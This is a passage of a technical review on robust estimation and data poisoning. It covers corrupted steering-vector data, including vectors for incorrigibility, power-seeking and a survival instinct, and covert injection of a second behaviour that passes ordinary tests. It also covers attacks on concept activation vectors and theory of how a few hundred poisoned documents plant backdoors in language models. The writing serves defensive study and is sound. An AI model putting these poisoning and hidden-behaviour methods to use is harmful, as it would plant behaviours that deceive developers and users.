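Anderson and Phillips tested how well these estimators work when there are about as many dimensions as examples, or more. Their standard experiment used 500 examples in 500 dimensions, with 10 per cent of the examples corrupted. The original filter did much worse than the plain mean. Its threshold at ε = 0.1 is 1.69, which is reasonable when data is plentiful. But with few examples, random variation alone makes the data look unusually variable in some direction. For clean normal data, the largest variance in any direction of the sample is about (1 + √(d/n))², which is 4 when n = d. The variance therefore never fell low enough for the filter to stop, and it kept discarding examples until very few were left. Its average error of 13.49 is roughly the error from averaging three clean examples.

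The correction raises the threshold to (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)², about 6 in this case. Anderson and Phillips made the same change to quantum entropy scoring, a related method that scores each example on all the high-variance directions together instead of only the top one. The table gives the average distance from the true mean over five runs in 500 dimensions.

| Estimator | 500 examples | 200 examples |
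|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Halving method | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| Filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |

Averaging only the clean examples would give an error of about 1.05 with 500 examples and 1.67 with 200, so the corrected methods removed nearly all of the poison's harm. But the higher threshold weakens the certificate, because with 500 examples, poison could move the mean by roughly 0.75 without exceeding the threshold. That shift is still smaller than the sampling error.

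In further tests with poisoned examples hidden at an ordinary distance, the coordinate-wise and geometric medians did considerably worse than the corrected methods, even with plenty of data. At high levels of corruption, they seemed to do worse than the plain mean. No method beat the plain mean when the adversary only deleted examples, and none noticeably improved on it when the data was clean.

All of these tests used artificial data with a known bell-curve shape. For a more realistic test, Anderson and Phillips had ChatGPT write 400 sentences in which "field" meant open land and 400 in which it meant a branch of study. They recorded four language models' internal representations of the word, which had 384 to 768 dimensions, and tried to recover the mean of the "land" representations after mixing in up to 45 per cent "study" representations.

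Here the corrected filter failed badly on every model, doing worse than the plain mean even when there was no corruption. Anderson and Phillips attribute this to the filter requiring the true covariance, which they could only approximate by rescaling all the data by a single factor. The halving method gave inconsistent results. Quantum entropy scoring came close to the mean of the clean examples on all four models, but only with an extra rule that stopped it once it had discarded more than twice the expected share of corruption.

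Two simpler methods also beat the plain mean. Median of means splits the data into ten chunks, averages each chunk, and takes the coordinate-wise median of the ten averages. The other method, a simplified version of an estimator by Lee and Valiant, roughly estimates the mean from half of the data, then averages the other half without the points farthest from that estimate. It did less well on two other datasets, one of cat pictures contaminated with dog pictures and one of representations of pleasant and unpleasant words.

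More data would not necessarily have fixed the filter's poor performance. In the experiment with cats and dogs, only quantum entropy scoring and median of means clearly beat the plain mean, even when examples far outnumbered dimensions. The shape of the clean data seems to matter at least as much as its quantity. Anderson and Phillips also tried artificial clean data in three separate clusters. On this data, the filter and the halving method got much worse as corruption increased. They suspect that the algorithms were discarding one of the clean clusters as outliers.

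## How much corruption turns a concept direction?

Most steering vectors still worked when Anderson and colleagues corrupted 10 to 20 per cent of the example pairs used to compute them, but steering could deteriorate badly beyond that. In theory, steering vectors should be very fragile, because each is the difference between two plain averages, and an attacker can move a plain average any distance with a single bad value.

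The researchers used three open models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Mistral and OLMo 2 with 7 billion each. They steered each model towards six behaviours from Anthropic's public test sets: seeking power, seeking wealth, a survival instinct, coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, and incorrigibility (resisting changes to one's goals). For each behaviour, they used 800 pairs of answers to produce the steering vector and another 200 to test it. They steered towards incorrigibility rather than corrigibility because the models were already so corrigible that there was little room for an increase.

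For each model and behaviour, the researchers tried steering strengths from −2 to 2 with the clean vector and picked the largest strength at which the effect was still growing. They then used that strength for every corrupted vector, without compensating if corruption had made the vector shorter.

Random text did the least damage. For most behaviours, steering changed little even when random sentences replaced 40 per cent of the pairs. Swapping the labels, so that the answer showing the trait counted as the one lacking it, did more harm. Steering lost much of its effect on most behaviours when more than 20 per cent of the pairs were swapped. Pairs taken from a different behaviour had the strongest effect, and could both weaken the intended behaviour and introduce the other one.

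### Shrinking and turning

Some simple arithmetic accounts for most of these differences. Let v be the vector from clean pairs. A pair with swapped labels contributes −v on average instead of v, so if a fraction ε of the pairs have swapped labels, the result is

(1 − ε)v + ε(−v) = (1 − 2ε)v.

The vector gets shorter but does not turn. If the corrupted pairs are random text, both halves of each pair come from the same source, so their difference averages zero and the result is (1 − ε)v. This vector also keeps its direction, and it shrinks half as fast as the first.

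Pairs from another behaviour have a steering vector of their own, w. Mixing them in gives (1 − ε)v + εw, which does turn. If v and w are equally long and their cosine similarity is c, the angle θ between the result and v satisfies

tan θ = ε√(1 − c²) / (1 − ε + εc).

The denominator is the projected length of the new vector, as a share of the old length.

Anderson and colleagues measured how similar Llama's vector for coordinating with other AIs is to two of its other vectors. The cosine similarity was −0.67 with the vector for incorrigibility and 0.80 with the vector for seeking power. The table applies the formulas to these two pairs, assuming the vectors are equally long. Its figures are calculations, not results from the study.

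| Corrupted pairs | Random text: length | Swapped labels: length | Opposed behaviour (c = −0.67): length and turn | Related behaviour (c = 0.80): length and turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83, 5° | 0.98, 4° |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67, 13° | 0.96, 7° |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50, 24° | 0.94, 11° |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33, 42° | 0.92, 15° |

The geometry Anderson and colleagues measured fits this well. Random text and swapped labels barely changed the vector's cosine similarity with the clean vector, though swapped labels shortened it much more. Only data for another behaviour turned the vector systematically. The calculation also fits the different tolerances for random text and swapped labels. Replacing 40 per cent of the pairs with random text leaves the vector the same length as swapping 20 per cent of the labels, and swapped labels began to do serious harm at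 roughly that 20 per cent level.

If 20 per cent of the labels were swapped, multiplying the steering strength by 1.67 would restore the original effect. Anderson and colleagues point out that this kind of corruption would barely affect a method that tuned the strength afterwards.

Swapped labels would still turn the vector somewhat, because individual pairs vary. Swapping labels shrinks the average but not the random scatter around it. Suppose single pairs scatter around v by about v's length. With 800 pairs, swapping 20 per cent of them at random would turn the vector by about 3 degrees, 40 per cent by 10 degrees, and 49 per cent by 60 degrees. With only 80 pairs, swapping 40 per cent would turn it by 29 degrees. So the number of clean examples matters as well as the corrupted share, especially near 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent, the vector points backwards, and no positive strength can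 fix it.

### Why a plain average holds up

The mean has a breakdown point of zero only if bad values can be arbitrarily large. A corrupted text can't produce an arbitrarily large activation, because it passes through the model like any other text, and real text yields activations within a limited range.

This limit gives the direction a breakdown point above zero. Suppose the average difference of the corrupted pairs is at most k times as long as v. The corrupted vector then lies within kε times v's length of (1 − ε)v, so the direction can turn by at most the angle whose sine is kε/(1 − ε). For k = 1, this is 6 degrees at 10 per cent corruption, 14 degrees at 20 per cent and 25 degrees at 30 per cent. The opposed behaviour in the table comes close to these limits, so other corrupted pairs of that size could have turned the direction only slightly further.

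The vector reverses completely only when the corrupted fraction exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 50 per cent for k = 1, 20 per cent for k = 4 and 10 per cent for k = 9. It approaches zero as k grows without limit, which is the classical result for the mean.

Anderson and colleagues also ran a test without any such limit, by editing the activations directly. They made 30 per cent of the data outliers and placed them in a random direction, far enough away to turn the vector by a chosen angle. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to v, so by the formula, turning the vector 60 degrees requires outliers whose difference is about four times as long as v.

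Steering got worse as the angle grew, but the results varied a lot across three trials, and moderate turns often did little harm. Some turns even raised the average score. The researchers conclude that steering works within a cone of directions around the clean vector. This would explain much of the tolerance for text-based corruption, since the table shows that the vector turns by only 13 degrees when 20 per cent of the pairs come from an opposed behaviour.

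The experiments also give some evidence that vectors from corrupted text keep the model's activations within their normal range. Models steered with these vectors scored about as well on 100 general-knowledge questions as they did without steering. Scores varied more with the directly edited vectors, which may sometimes have pushed activations outside that range.

But bounded activations don't guarantee small errors. Two ordinary activations can differ by much more than v, and an attacker who knows the model can look for texts that exploit this. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) found that small optimised edits, spread over the pairs, raised the cosine similarity with a second, unwanted direction from at most 0.10 to between 0.22 and 0.59. The contamination fraction describes such data poorly, because the data contain partial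 errors spread over many examples. The tolerance of 10 to 20 per cent therefore applies to text that nobody has optimised against the model.

### Bringing in a second behaviour

Coordinated corruption can affect two behaviours at once. The vector for coordinating with other AIs has a cosine similarity of −0.67 with the incorrigibility vector, so clean steering with it should also push the model away from incorrigibility. Mixing in incorrigibility data weakens that push. If the two vectors are equally long, the push disappears at 40 per cent corruption and reverses above that. Some of the apparent gain in incorrigibility may therefore just be the loss of a useful side effect of clean steering.

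For this pair of behaviours, Llama's scores changed as expected, with the intended behaviour falling and the injected one, incorrigibility, rising. In Mistral and OLMo, the intended behaviour weakened similarly, but the incorrigibility score didn't rise. Anderson and colleagues describe such disagreements between models as rare, and suggest that the range of directions that work differs from model to model.

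When the two behaviours had similar vectors, corruption had less effect, and in several cases it improved steering towards the intended behaviour. The researchers guess that a mixture of related examples may capture a broader concept. But steering still shifted towards the injected behaviour. This corruption is easy to miss because someone who tests only the intended behaviour will see that the vector works. For example, a wealth-seeking vector built partly from power-seeking data might pass every test of wealth-seeking.

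Clean vectors have side effects too, so a test for side effects needs one as a baseline. According to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering with clean vectors lowered the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) by as much as 50 per cent or raised it by as much as 57 per cent, depending on the behaviour. The paper attributes these changes to an overlap between the steering vectors and the model's representation of refusal.

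The vectors for power-seeking and incorrigibility had a cosine similarity of −0.57 in Llama, even though one might expect a power-seeking model to resist correction. A curator therefore couldn't have predicted the effect of mixing these datasets from their names alone. Perhaps both vectors partly encode something else, such as whether the model agrees to a proposal.

The researchers also measured behaviour by counting how often the model chose the answer showing the trait, and by having a second model rate free-form answers from 0 to 10. Both measures gave results broadly similar to the main ones, but noisier.

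### Replacing the plain average

A steering vector is computed from two averages, so the obvious defence is to use a robust mean estimator for both. Anderson and colleagues tried several, and the one from Lee and Valiant's *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions* (2022) worked best. The version described for steering makes a first estimate of the mean, then gives less weight to the examples farthest from it instead of removing them. Lee and Valiant studied clean data with occasional extreme values, not planted data.

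With up to 30 per cent random text, the method's vector steered as well as one built from the clean pairs alone. With swapped labels, it nearly matched the clean vector except at 40 per cent. With data from opposed behaviours, it protected the intended behaviour and kept most of the injected one out. The method made almost no difference when the data was clean, so using it as a precaution has little downside.

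A rough calculation suggests why the method handles a few swapped labels well but fails when there are many. Among the activations labelled as showing the trait, the correctly labelled ones centre on one point and the swapped ones on another, a distance ‖v‖ away. If a fraction ε are swapped, the average of all these activations lies a fraction ε of the way from the first point to the second. If both groups scatter equally, the mean squared distance from this average is larger for the swapped examples by (1 − 2ε)‖v‖². This gap is 0.8‖v‖² at 10 per cent corruption but only 0.2‖v‖² at 40 per cent, which ordinary variation between examples can easily hide.

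The robust method had the most difficulty when the injected behaviour was related to the intended one. When Anderson and colleagues corrupted wealth-seeking data with power-seeking data, the robust vector ended up closer to power-seeking than the plain average did, because the method had treated genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers. Where two groups overlap, an example's distance from the average mostly depends on how unusual it is within its own group. If the clean examples are more varied than the injected ones, the method will remove clean examples first. For most related pairs, the method still reduced the injected behaviour, but it often weakened the intended one somewhat too.

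The other estimators did consistently worse, and most gave nearly the same vector as the plain average. This seems to happen with median of means because the bad examples are spread at random over its chunks. If 10 per cent of 800 examples are bad, each of the ten chunks contains about eight bad ones. All ten averages then shift by about the same amount, and so does their median. The method helps only if the bad examples are concentrated in a few chunks.

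Quantum entropy scoring came close to the clean mean in the experiments with the word "field", but it often found no outliers in the steering data. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the clean data not being normally distributed and to the small number of examples. Llama's activations have d = 3,072 dimensions, so 800 pairs are far fewer than the roughly d/ε² examples the theory requires.

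Anderson and Phillips recommend a corrected threshold for small samples. With 800 examples in 3,072 dimensions, the method would discard data under this threshold only if the variance in some direction reached about 11 times the expected value. A modest shift between two behaviours could easily stay below that.

More data did not solve the problem. Anderson and colleagues ran another experiment with 8,068 training pairs, more than twice the number of dimensions. The results varied less between runs, but corruption did about as much harm as before. Lee and Valiant's method repaired only part of the damage. This fits the theory for a single number.

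Taking the difference within each pair, then averaging those differences robustly, didn't consistently help either. With a plain average, the order of differencing and averaging doesn't matter. With robust estimators, the paired version usually removed less of the corruption.

Many of these methods also need an estimate of the corrupted share. In their earlier tests on artificial data, Anderson and Phillips usually supplied the true share, which a real user wouldn't know. The best methods worked well as long as the estimate was not too low. But the simplified version of Lee and Valiant's method did noticeably worse on clean data when the estimate was high, because it threw away many good examples.

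### Attacks on concept activation vectors

Image researchers had studied a similar weakness before steering language models became common. The vectors that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues extracted for concepts such as "striped" are called concept activation vectors. Researchers mainly use them to test whether a concept affects a classifier's predictions. They move an image's activations slightly along the "striped" direction and measure how much the classifier's confidence in "zebra" rises. The average rise over many zebra images is the concept's score.

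Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that subtle changes to the concept images can reverse the conclusion. They altered all 40 striped images used for each vector but left the classifier and the zebra images unchanged. At one layer, the score for stripes fell from 0.90 to 0.39. Adding random noise to the same images lowered it to 0.62, so the method was somewhat fragile even without an attacker.

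In the opposite kind of attack, altered pictures of corgis made "corgi" appear important for recognising honeycombs. The altered pictures also worked against classifiers with other architectures, including ones the attack was not designed for.

These results are consistent with the tolerance that Anderson and colleagues found for steering vectors, because Brown and Kvinge altered every positive example. The practical risk comes from the small number of images. Researchers may reuse a shared set of 40 examples many times, so anyone who changed it once would affect every later analysis.

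The examples that *lack* the concept matter just as much. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, analysed vectors computed as a difference of means. If the concept examples have mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂, and the n₁ non-concept examples have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, then the vector has

mean μ₂ − μ₁ and covariance Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂,

where n₂ is the number of concept examples. More examples reduce only the covariance, and shifting μ₁ moves the vector exactly as far as shifting μ₂.

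It is hard to say what the correct μ₁ would be, because the non-concept images might contain random photographs, other textures or pure noise, and each choice gives "striped" a different direction. Schnoor and colleagues call this choice rather arbitrary and argue that earlier work largely overlooked it. To show the worst case, they manipulated the vector directly in activation space and raised or lowered the scores of chosen classes. That experiment shows how much the scores depend on the vector, but not how many bad examples would produce such a vector.

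One proposed defence is to combine vectors from several layers, so that an attack on a single layer has less effect. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) did this for three image classifiers and reported more stable scores across layers and less sensitivity to attack.

### When the network learns from wrong concept labels

The model stayed fixed in all the experiments so far, but a concept bottleneck model has to learn its concepts from labels. For each image, a first network predicts a list of human-defined concepts, such as "grey back" or "orange beak". A second, much simpler model then uses only this list to name the species. A user can read the list to see why the model chose a species and can correct individual entries.

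In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Park, Mun and colleagues trained such models on 200 bird species with 112 concepts, after flipping each concept label with a fixed probability. The table shows the results. The alignment score measures how well the network's internal representations match the true concepts.

| Flipped concept labels | Concepts predicted correctly | Species predicted correctly | Alignment score |
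|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 71.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 58.4% |

Noise of 10 per cent reduced species accuracy by 16.6 percentage points. Steering vectors tolerate much more corruption, although swapped labels are a similar kind of error. The difference is partly because each species prediction depends on many concepts. With 112 concepts, the concept accuracies in the table correspond to about 4 wrong entries per image without noise, 9 at 20 per cent and 16 at 40 per cent. Similar species may differ in only a few concepts, so a few wrong entries can change the predicted species.

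The effect of noise also depends heavily on the dataset. On a set of animal photographs, 20 per cent noise lowered accuracy only from 86.5 to 82.3 per cent, but 40 per cent noise lowered it to 41.9 per cent.

Park and colleagues flipped labels at the same rate for every concept, but about 23 per cent of the concepts accounted for most of the damage. At 20 per cent noise, accuracy on these susceptible concepts averaged 66.5 per cent, against 99.0 per cent for the rest. At 40 per cent noise, their accuracy fell to 39.6 per cent, worse than guessing, while the rest stayed at 98.6 per cent. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts most important for identifying the species were all susceptible.

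The researchers suggest that susceptible concepts may be more ambiguous, and that noise makes rare concepts harder to learn. For example, suppose a feature appears in 5 per cent of images. After 10 per cent of the labels are flipped, 4.5 per cent of all images are correctly labelled "yes" and 9.5 per cent are wrongly labelled "yes". This means 68 per cent of the "yes" labels are wrong, nearly seven times the overall error rate. At 20 per cent noise, 83 per cent are wrong. A network trained on such labels may learn to answer "no" too often, which would explain an accuracy below 50 per cent on features that a bird does have.

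Steering data avoids this problem because each pair contributes one example with the trait and one without it. Swapping the two examples in a share ε of the pairs puts the same share of wrong examples in both groups. A safety dataset with few harmful examples and many harmless ones would be closer to the bird data. Even a low overall rate of random labelling errors could then leave the harmful class with more mislabelled harmless examples than harmful ones.

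Correcting the concepts after training did not undo all the damage. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model trained on clean labels named 99.8 per cent of the birds correctly. The model trained with 20 per cent noise named 95.7 per cent correctly, but the one trained with 40 per cent noise managed only 53.1 per cent, well below the clean model's accuracy without corrections. The second stage had learned the wrong connections between concepts and species, so it often named the wrong bird even when given the correct concepts.

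## What does theory predict for a trained neural network?

A steering vector is a difference of two averages, so the theory of averages applies to it almost directly. Training is harder to analyse because a network's parameters result from a long series of small adjustments. Theorists have proved some results, mostly for models much simpler than a language model. These results suggest that a small share of bad data should do little harm to average performance unless the data are implausibly extreme, but that a tiny share of the training data can determine what the model does on rare inputs.

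### When one value can ruin a network

Regression networks most closely resemble the classical problem. They output a number, such as a temperature, rather than a class or a word. Developers usually train them by least squares, adjusting the parameters to minimize the average squared error. A network that could output only one constant would output the mean of the training values, and one bad value can move a mean any distance. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, argues that full networks have the same weakness, because one corrupted value among n can drive the parameters to infinity. The breakdown point, which is the smallest share of bad data that can do this, is therefore 1/n.

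Many developers cap the size of each adjustment, which stops a single example from causing a huge jump. According to Werner, this only delays the breakdown, because capped adjustments in the same direction still add up without limit if training continues forever. Werner's definition therefore doesn't count a network as robust just because training stopped early, since an untrained network would then count as robust too.

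The argument about capped adjustments seems too strong for simple models, where clean examples counteract the bad ones. A model that outputs one constant and minimises the average absolute error will output the median. Each example's effect on that model is capped, yet the median withstands almost 50 per cent bad data. The argument is more convincing for a flexible network, which can move its output towards the bad value at an input where no clean examples counteract it.

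Ignoring the largest adjustments works better. With 100 examples, a procedure that ignores the 20 largest adjustments at every step breaks down only when 21 values are bad. But an attacker who can edit the bad values throughout training could keep them close to the network's current predictions, so that the procedure ignores clean examples instead.

Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, replace the usual loss with one that has a setting, β. At β = 0, it gives ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which is the same as least squares if the noise is normally distributed. Above 0, it reduces the influence of examples that lie far from the network's prediction. For normal noise, the loss multiplies the influence of an example r standard deviations away by e^(−βr²/2). With β = 0.5, this factor is 0.78 at one standard deviation, 0.11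 at three, and about one in 70 billion at ten.

Ghosh and Jana prove that the breakdown point is 0 for β = 0 and 1/2 for every β above 0 and up to 1. As with the median, a breakdown point of 1/2 means only that the error stays finite with up to 50 per cent bad values. The theorem covers only bad values that run off to infinity, in the sense that the share of them inside any fixed range shrinks to zero. The new loss does little about bad values that stay close to the clean ones. For example, a value that is wrong by one standard deviation keeps 78 per cent of its pull.

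The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the true relationship, that the noise has a known type of distribution, and that training finds the best parameters overall. Ghosh and Jana prove only that their actual algorithm reaches a point where small adjustments no longer help. Their simulations used small networks and a few hundred data points per task.

Language models differ greatly from this setting. In pretraining, the correct answer is a token from a fixed list, so no training target can be arbitrarily large. The gradient of the standard loss with respect to each token's score is the difference between the model's predicted probability and 0 or 1, which is never more than 1 in size. Unlike one wrong number in least squares, one wrong token therefore can't produce an arbitrarily large gradient on the output scores. For a language model, it is more useful to ask how much a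 given share of bad text changes the model.

### Why ordinary bad data should cost little

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, answer this for smooth losses and small contamination fractions. Write θ for the list of all the model's parameters, L_P(θ) for its average loss on the clean source, and L_Q(θ) for its average loss on the bad source. Training on a Huber mixture minimises

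(1 − ε)L_P(θ) + εL_Q(θ).

Suppose that clean training would end at θ₀, the bottom of a valley in L_P. The clean loss has no slope there, but the bad data's loss generally does. Call that slope g. The slope of the mixture at θ₀ is then εg, and training will move the parameters until the slope is zero again. A small move δ changes the slope by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of the clean loss's curvatures (its second derivatives). The new resting point is where the two cancel:

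εg + Hδ = 0, so δ = −εH⁻¹g.

The parameters therefore move in proportion to ε. The clean loss rises more slowly, because the bottom of a valley is nearly flat. If the loss used for evaluation has the same curvature as the training loss, the rise is

½δᵀHδ = ½ε²gᵀH⁻¹g.

Ten times less contamination should therefore do a hundred times less damage to the clean loss.

The mean is the simplest example. It minimises the average of ½(θ − x)², which has a curvature of 1. If the clean values average 0 and the bad ones average q, then g = −q, and the formula correctly predicts that the estimate moves by εq. The clean loss rises by ½ε²q². In Hampel's terms, −H⁻¹g is an influence function.

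The square law applies to the clean loss because clean training had already minimised it. Other measurements, such as how often a model refuses a certain kind of request, are not at a minimum at θ₀, so they should change roughly in proportion to ε. At 1 per cent contamination, ε is a hundred times larger than ε², so a developer who monitored only the clean loss could miss a real change in behaviour.

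The derivation needs curvature in every direction. Lower curvature makes both the parameter shift and the rise in clean loss larger. With ε = 0.01 and a slope of 1, the parameters move by 0.01 in a direction with a curvature of 1, and the clean loss rises by 0.00005. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, they move by 1 and the loss rises by 0.005. Language models have many nearly flat directions, and their developers stop training long before the loss reaches a minimum.

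### What happened in real pretraining runs

Halder and colleagues also pretrained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text. They mixed in sequences in which a fixed trigger was followed by random characters or French text, and controlled the poisoned share of tokens. They used larger shares than most work on backdoors because they wanted to measure general damage. They compared each poisoned model with a clean model of the same size, trained for as many tokens on the same schedule.

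They measured damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The damage roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

but the exponent a was not the 2 that the derivation predicts, and generally not a whole number at all. Both a and C drifted during training. At the end of the planned training runs, both were higher for larger models. A higher exponent means that the damage shrinks faster as the contamination shrinks.

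A shortage of clean text may contribute to this result. If 10 per cent of the tokens are poison and the total is fixed, the model trains on 10 per cent less clean text than the model it is compared with. The effect of the missing text should be roughly proportional to ε, which would move the exponent towards 1. Halder and colleagues' analysis also has terms proportional to ε when training stops before the minimum.

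Neither effect produces a fractional power. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth loss with a proper minimum allows only whole powers of ε. They look for an explanation of fractional powers in heavy tails, meaning that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information.

The simplified model is a linear regression in which each example carries information about just one coordinate. A clean example's strength exceeds u with probability u^(−q), so a smaller q means heavier tails. The learner caps the influence of every example at a cutoff τ. Lowering τ limits the poison's influence but discards information from the strongest clean examples. The best cutoff depends on ε, and this dependence produces the fractional power.

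If data are plentiful, the cutoff introduces an error of order τ^(−(q−1)) and the poison adds one of order ετ. Both are of order ε^(1−1/q) when τ is about ε^(−1/q). The loss depends on the squared error, so the damage grows as ε^(2−2/q). The error before squaring agrees with classical robust statistics, where the unavoidable error for data with k bounded moments is of order ε^(1−1/k).

If there are about as many coordinates as examples, the damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)) instead. For q = 2, the exponent is 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with scarce data, so cutting the fraction of poisoned data a hundredfold reduces the damage a hundredfold when data is plentiful but tenfold when it is scarce. For q = 4, the exponents are 1.5 and 0.67. Simulations of the simplified model matched both formulas.

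The difference comes from how the poison is spread. With 100 coordinates, 1 per cent poison and a million examples, each coordinate gets about 10,000 examples, of which 100 are bad, so every coordinate is off by about 1 per cent of the largest possible error. With only 100 examples, one for each coordinate, a single coordinate gets the bad example and no clean one, so it is completely wrong and the other 99 are unaffected. If the largest possible error is 1, the squared errors add up to 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 in the first case and to 1 in the second, which is a hundred times larger because no clean examples dilute the bad one.

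Applying this model to real language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues suggest that training time acts as the cutoff. A model learns quickly along steep directions and slowly along flat ones, so longer training lets it learn more from the clean data but also reach the flat directions where poison has the most influence. If the unlearned part of the clean signal shrinks as T^(−β) with training time T (this β is unrelated to the loss of Ghosh and Jana), and the influence of the poison grows as T^γ, the exponent near the point of balance is 2β/(β + γ).

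To check for heavy tails, they measured the flattest directions of one model with 168 million parameters. With their default assumptions about the other quantities, this implies an exponent of about 1.14. But they expect the formula to hold for larger models, and only if training happens to stop near the point of balance. They call the link a modelling hypothesis.

Whichever exponent is right, very small amounts of poison should hardly change average performance. Suppose that 10 per cent contamination raises perplexity by 10 per cent. At 0.00016 per cent, the share in the largest model of Souly and colleagues, an exponent of 1 would predict a rise of 0.00016 per cent, and an exponent of 0.5 a rise of only 0.04 per cent. Halder and colleagues warn that the fitted law may not hold at such small fractions, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for 250 poisoned documents to noticeably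 raise the loss on clean data.

### The local share of poison

A backdoor acts only when its trigger is present, so its success depends on what else the training data contain for inputs with that trigger.

Let p(x) be the probability that the clean source produces the input x, and q(x) the probability that the bad source does. An example from the mixture is a clean x with probability (1 − ε)p(x) and a bad x with probability εq(x). Among all training examples with the input x, the bad ones therefore make up the share

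r(x) = εq(x) / ((1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x)).

r(x) is the share of the training data at x that is poisoned. Its average over the whole training set is ε. But if the clean source never produces x, then p(x) is zero, the two remaining terms cancel, and r(x) is 1 for any ε above zero.

The standard loss for language models is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. If the bad source always continues x in one way and the clean source never does, an ideal model would give the bad continuation a probability of r(x). If the clean examples all share a different continuation, a model that always picks the most likely one would switch to the bad continuation once r(x) passed 50 per cent. This is an inference from Bayes' rule, not a proven result about how language models train.

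The table shows how the local share for 250 poisoned documents depends on the number of clean documents with the same feature, such as a phrase or topic.

| Clean documents with the feature | Local share of poison |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 2,500 | 9% |
| 25,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

The first row covers a string that appears nowhere else, and the last covers a common topic. The overall contamination fraction could be the same for both, but the local share differs by a factor of 4,000.

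The effect on clean performance follows the same pattern. For a clean input x, an ideal model still gives the right continuation at least 1 − r(x) times the probability it would have had without the corruption. The loss on that input therefore rises by at most −log(1 − r(x)), which is about 0.00025 for the common topic. No clean inputs contain the unique string, so there is no clean loss to measure in that case.

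This removes much of the apparent conflict between steering vectors that tolerate 10 per cent corruption and backdoors that need 0.00016 per cent. In the steering experiments, all the pairs contribute to one average, so clean pairs outnumber corrupted ones nine to one in that average. The backdoor figure to compare with the 10 per cent is its local share, which is 100 per cent.

Corrupted data can have a high local share even without an attacker or a secret string. Suppose a fine-tuning set of a million examples includes 500 in which the model declines a particular kind of dangerous request. If another 250 show it complying, they make up 0.025 per cent of the whole set but a third of the examples of that kind of request. Similarly, if a faulty script garbles 250 of the 300 documents in a rare language, the local share for that language is 83 per cent.

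The bad data also don't have to be completely separate from the clean data. Suppose both are normally distributed along a line with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are some distance apart. With 5 per cent contamination, the local share of bad data at their centre exceeds one half once the distance is about 2.4 standard deviations. With 0.00016 per cent, the distance has to be about 5.2. A roughly 30,000-fold reduction in bad data therefore only about doubles the required distance, because clean data become rare so quickly away from their centre.

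### Room for a second behaviour

A model also needs enough flexibility to learn the planted behaviour without changing its other behaviour. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) calls this flexibility memorisation capacity. It is roughly the number of separate groups of inputs, practically absent from clean data, that a family of models can label in any way without changing its answers on the clean data. A backdoor attack exists if the capacity is above zero for inputs that an attacker can produce, and none can succeed if it is zero. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once.

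For example, suppose a linear classifier has three input features, but all the clean examples lie on the plane where the third feature is zero. The weight on the third feature doesn't affect the classifier's output on any clean example, so an attacker can change it freely, and no test on clean data will detect the effect. If the clean examples filled the whole space, any change to that weight would change the classifier's answers on some of them.

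Language models almost certainly have spare capacity, because clean text can contain only a minute fraction of the possible triggers. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows some 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, while the largest training set used by Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens. However, the theorem concerns classifiers with two classes and shows only that a suitable set of poisoned examples exists. It also assumes that the learner fits both the clean and the poisoned data.

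Theory also gives a count for linear classifiers. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of poisoned examples is of order (d + 1 + log(1/δ))/e, where d is the number of dimensions, e is the tolerated error on triggered inputs, and δ is the chance of failure. The formula does not include the number of clean examples, so the same count can be enough however large the dataset grows. With 4,096 dimensions and 5 per cent for both e and δ, that count is still about 82,000, ignoring constants. For a model with billions of parameters, a bound of this type would be in the billions, so it cannot explain why 250 documents were enough.

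### A single poisoned example

A small calculation shows how the local share relates to the earlier formula for the parameters. Suppose a linear model has a feature that equals s in every poisoned example. In clean examples it averages zero, has variance v, and is unrelated to the correct answer. The poisoned examples would be fitted perfectly if the feature contributed t to the output. Let w be the feature's weight, with the other weights fixed. Least-squares training with a small penalty λ on large weights minimises

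½ε(ws − t)² + ½(1 − ε)vw² + ½λw²,

and at the minimum the feature contributes

ws = t × εs² / (εs² + (1 − ε)v + λ).

The fraction has the same form as the local share, except that it depends on the size of the feature as well as the number of examples. With s = 1 and ε = 0.00016 per cent, the model learns only about 0.00016 per cent of the planted behaviour if the clean variance is 1, but 99 per cent if the clean variance is 0 and λ is 10⁻⁸. With no clean variance and no penalty, the clean loss has no curvature in this direction. The formula −εH⁻¹g would then require dividing by zero, so the argument that small contamination has small effects no longer applies.

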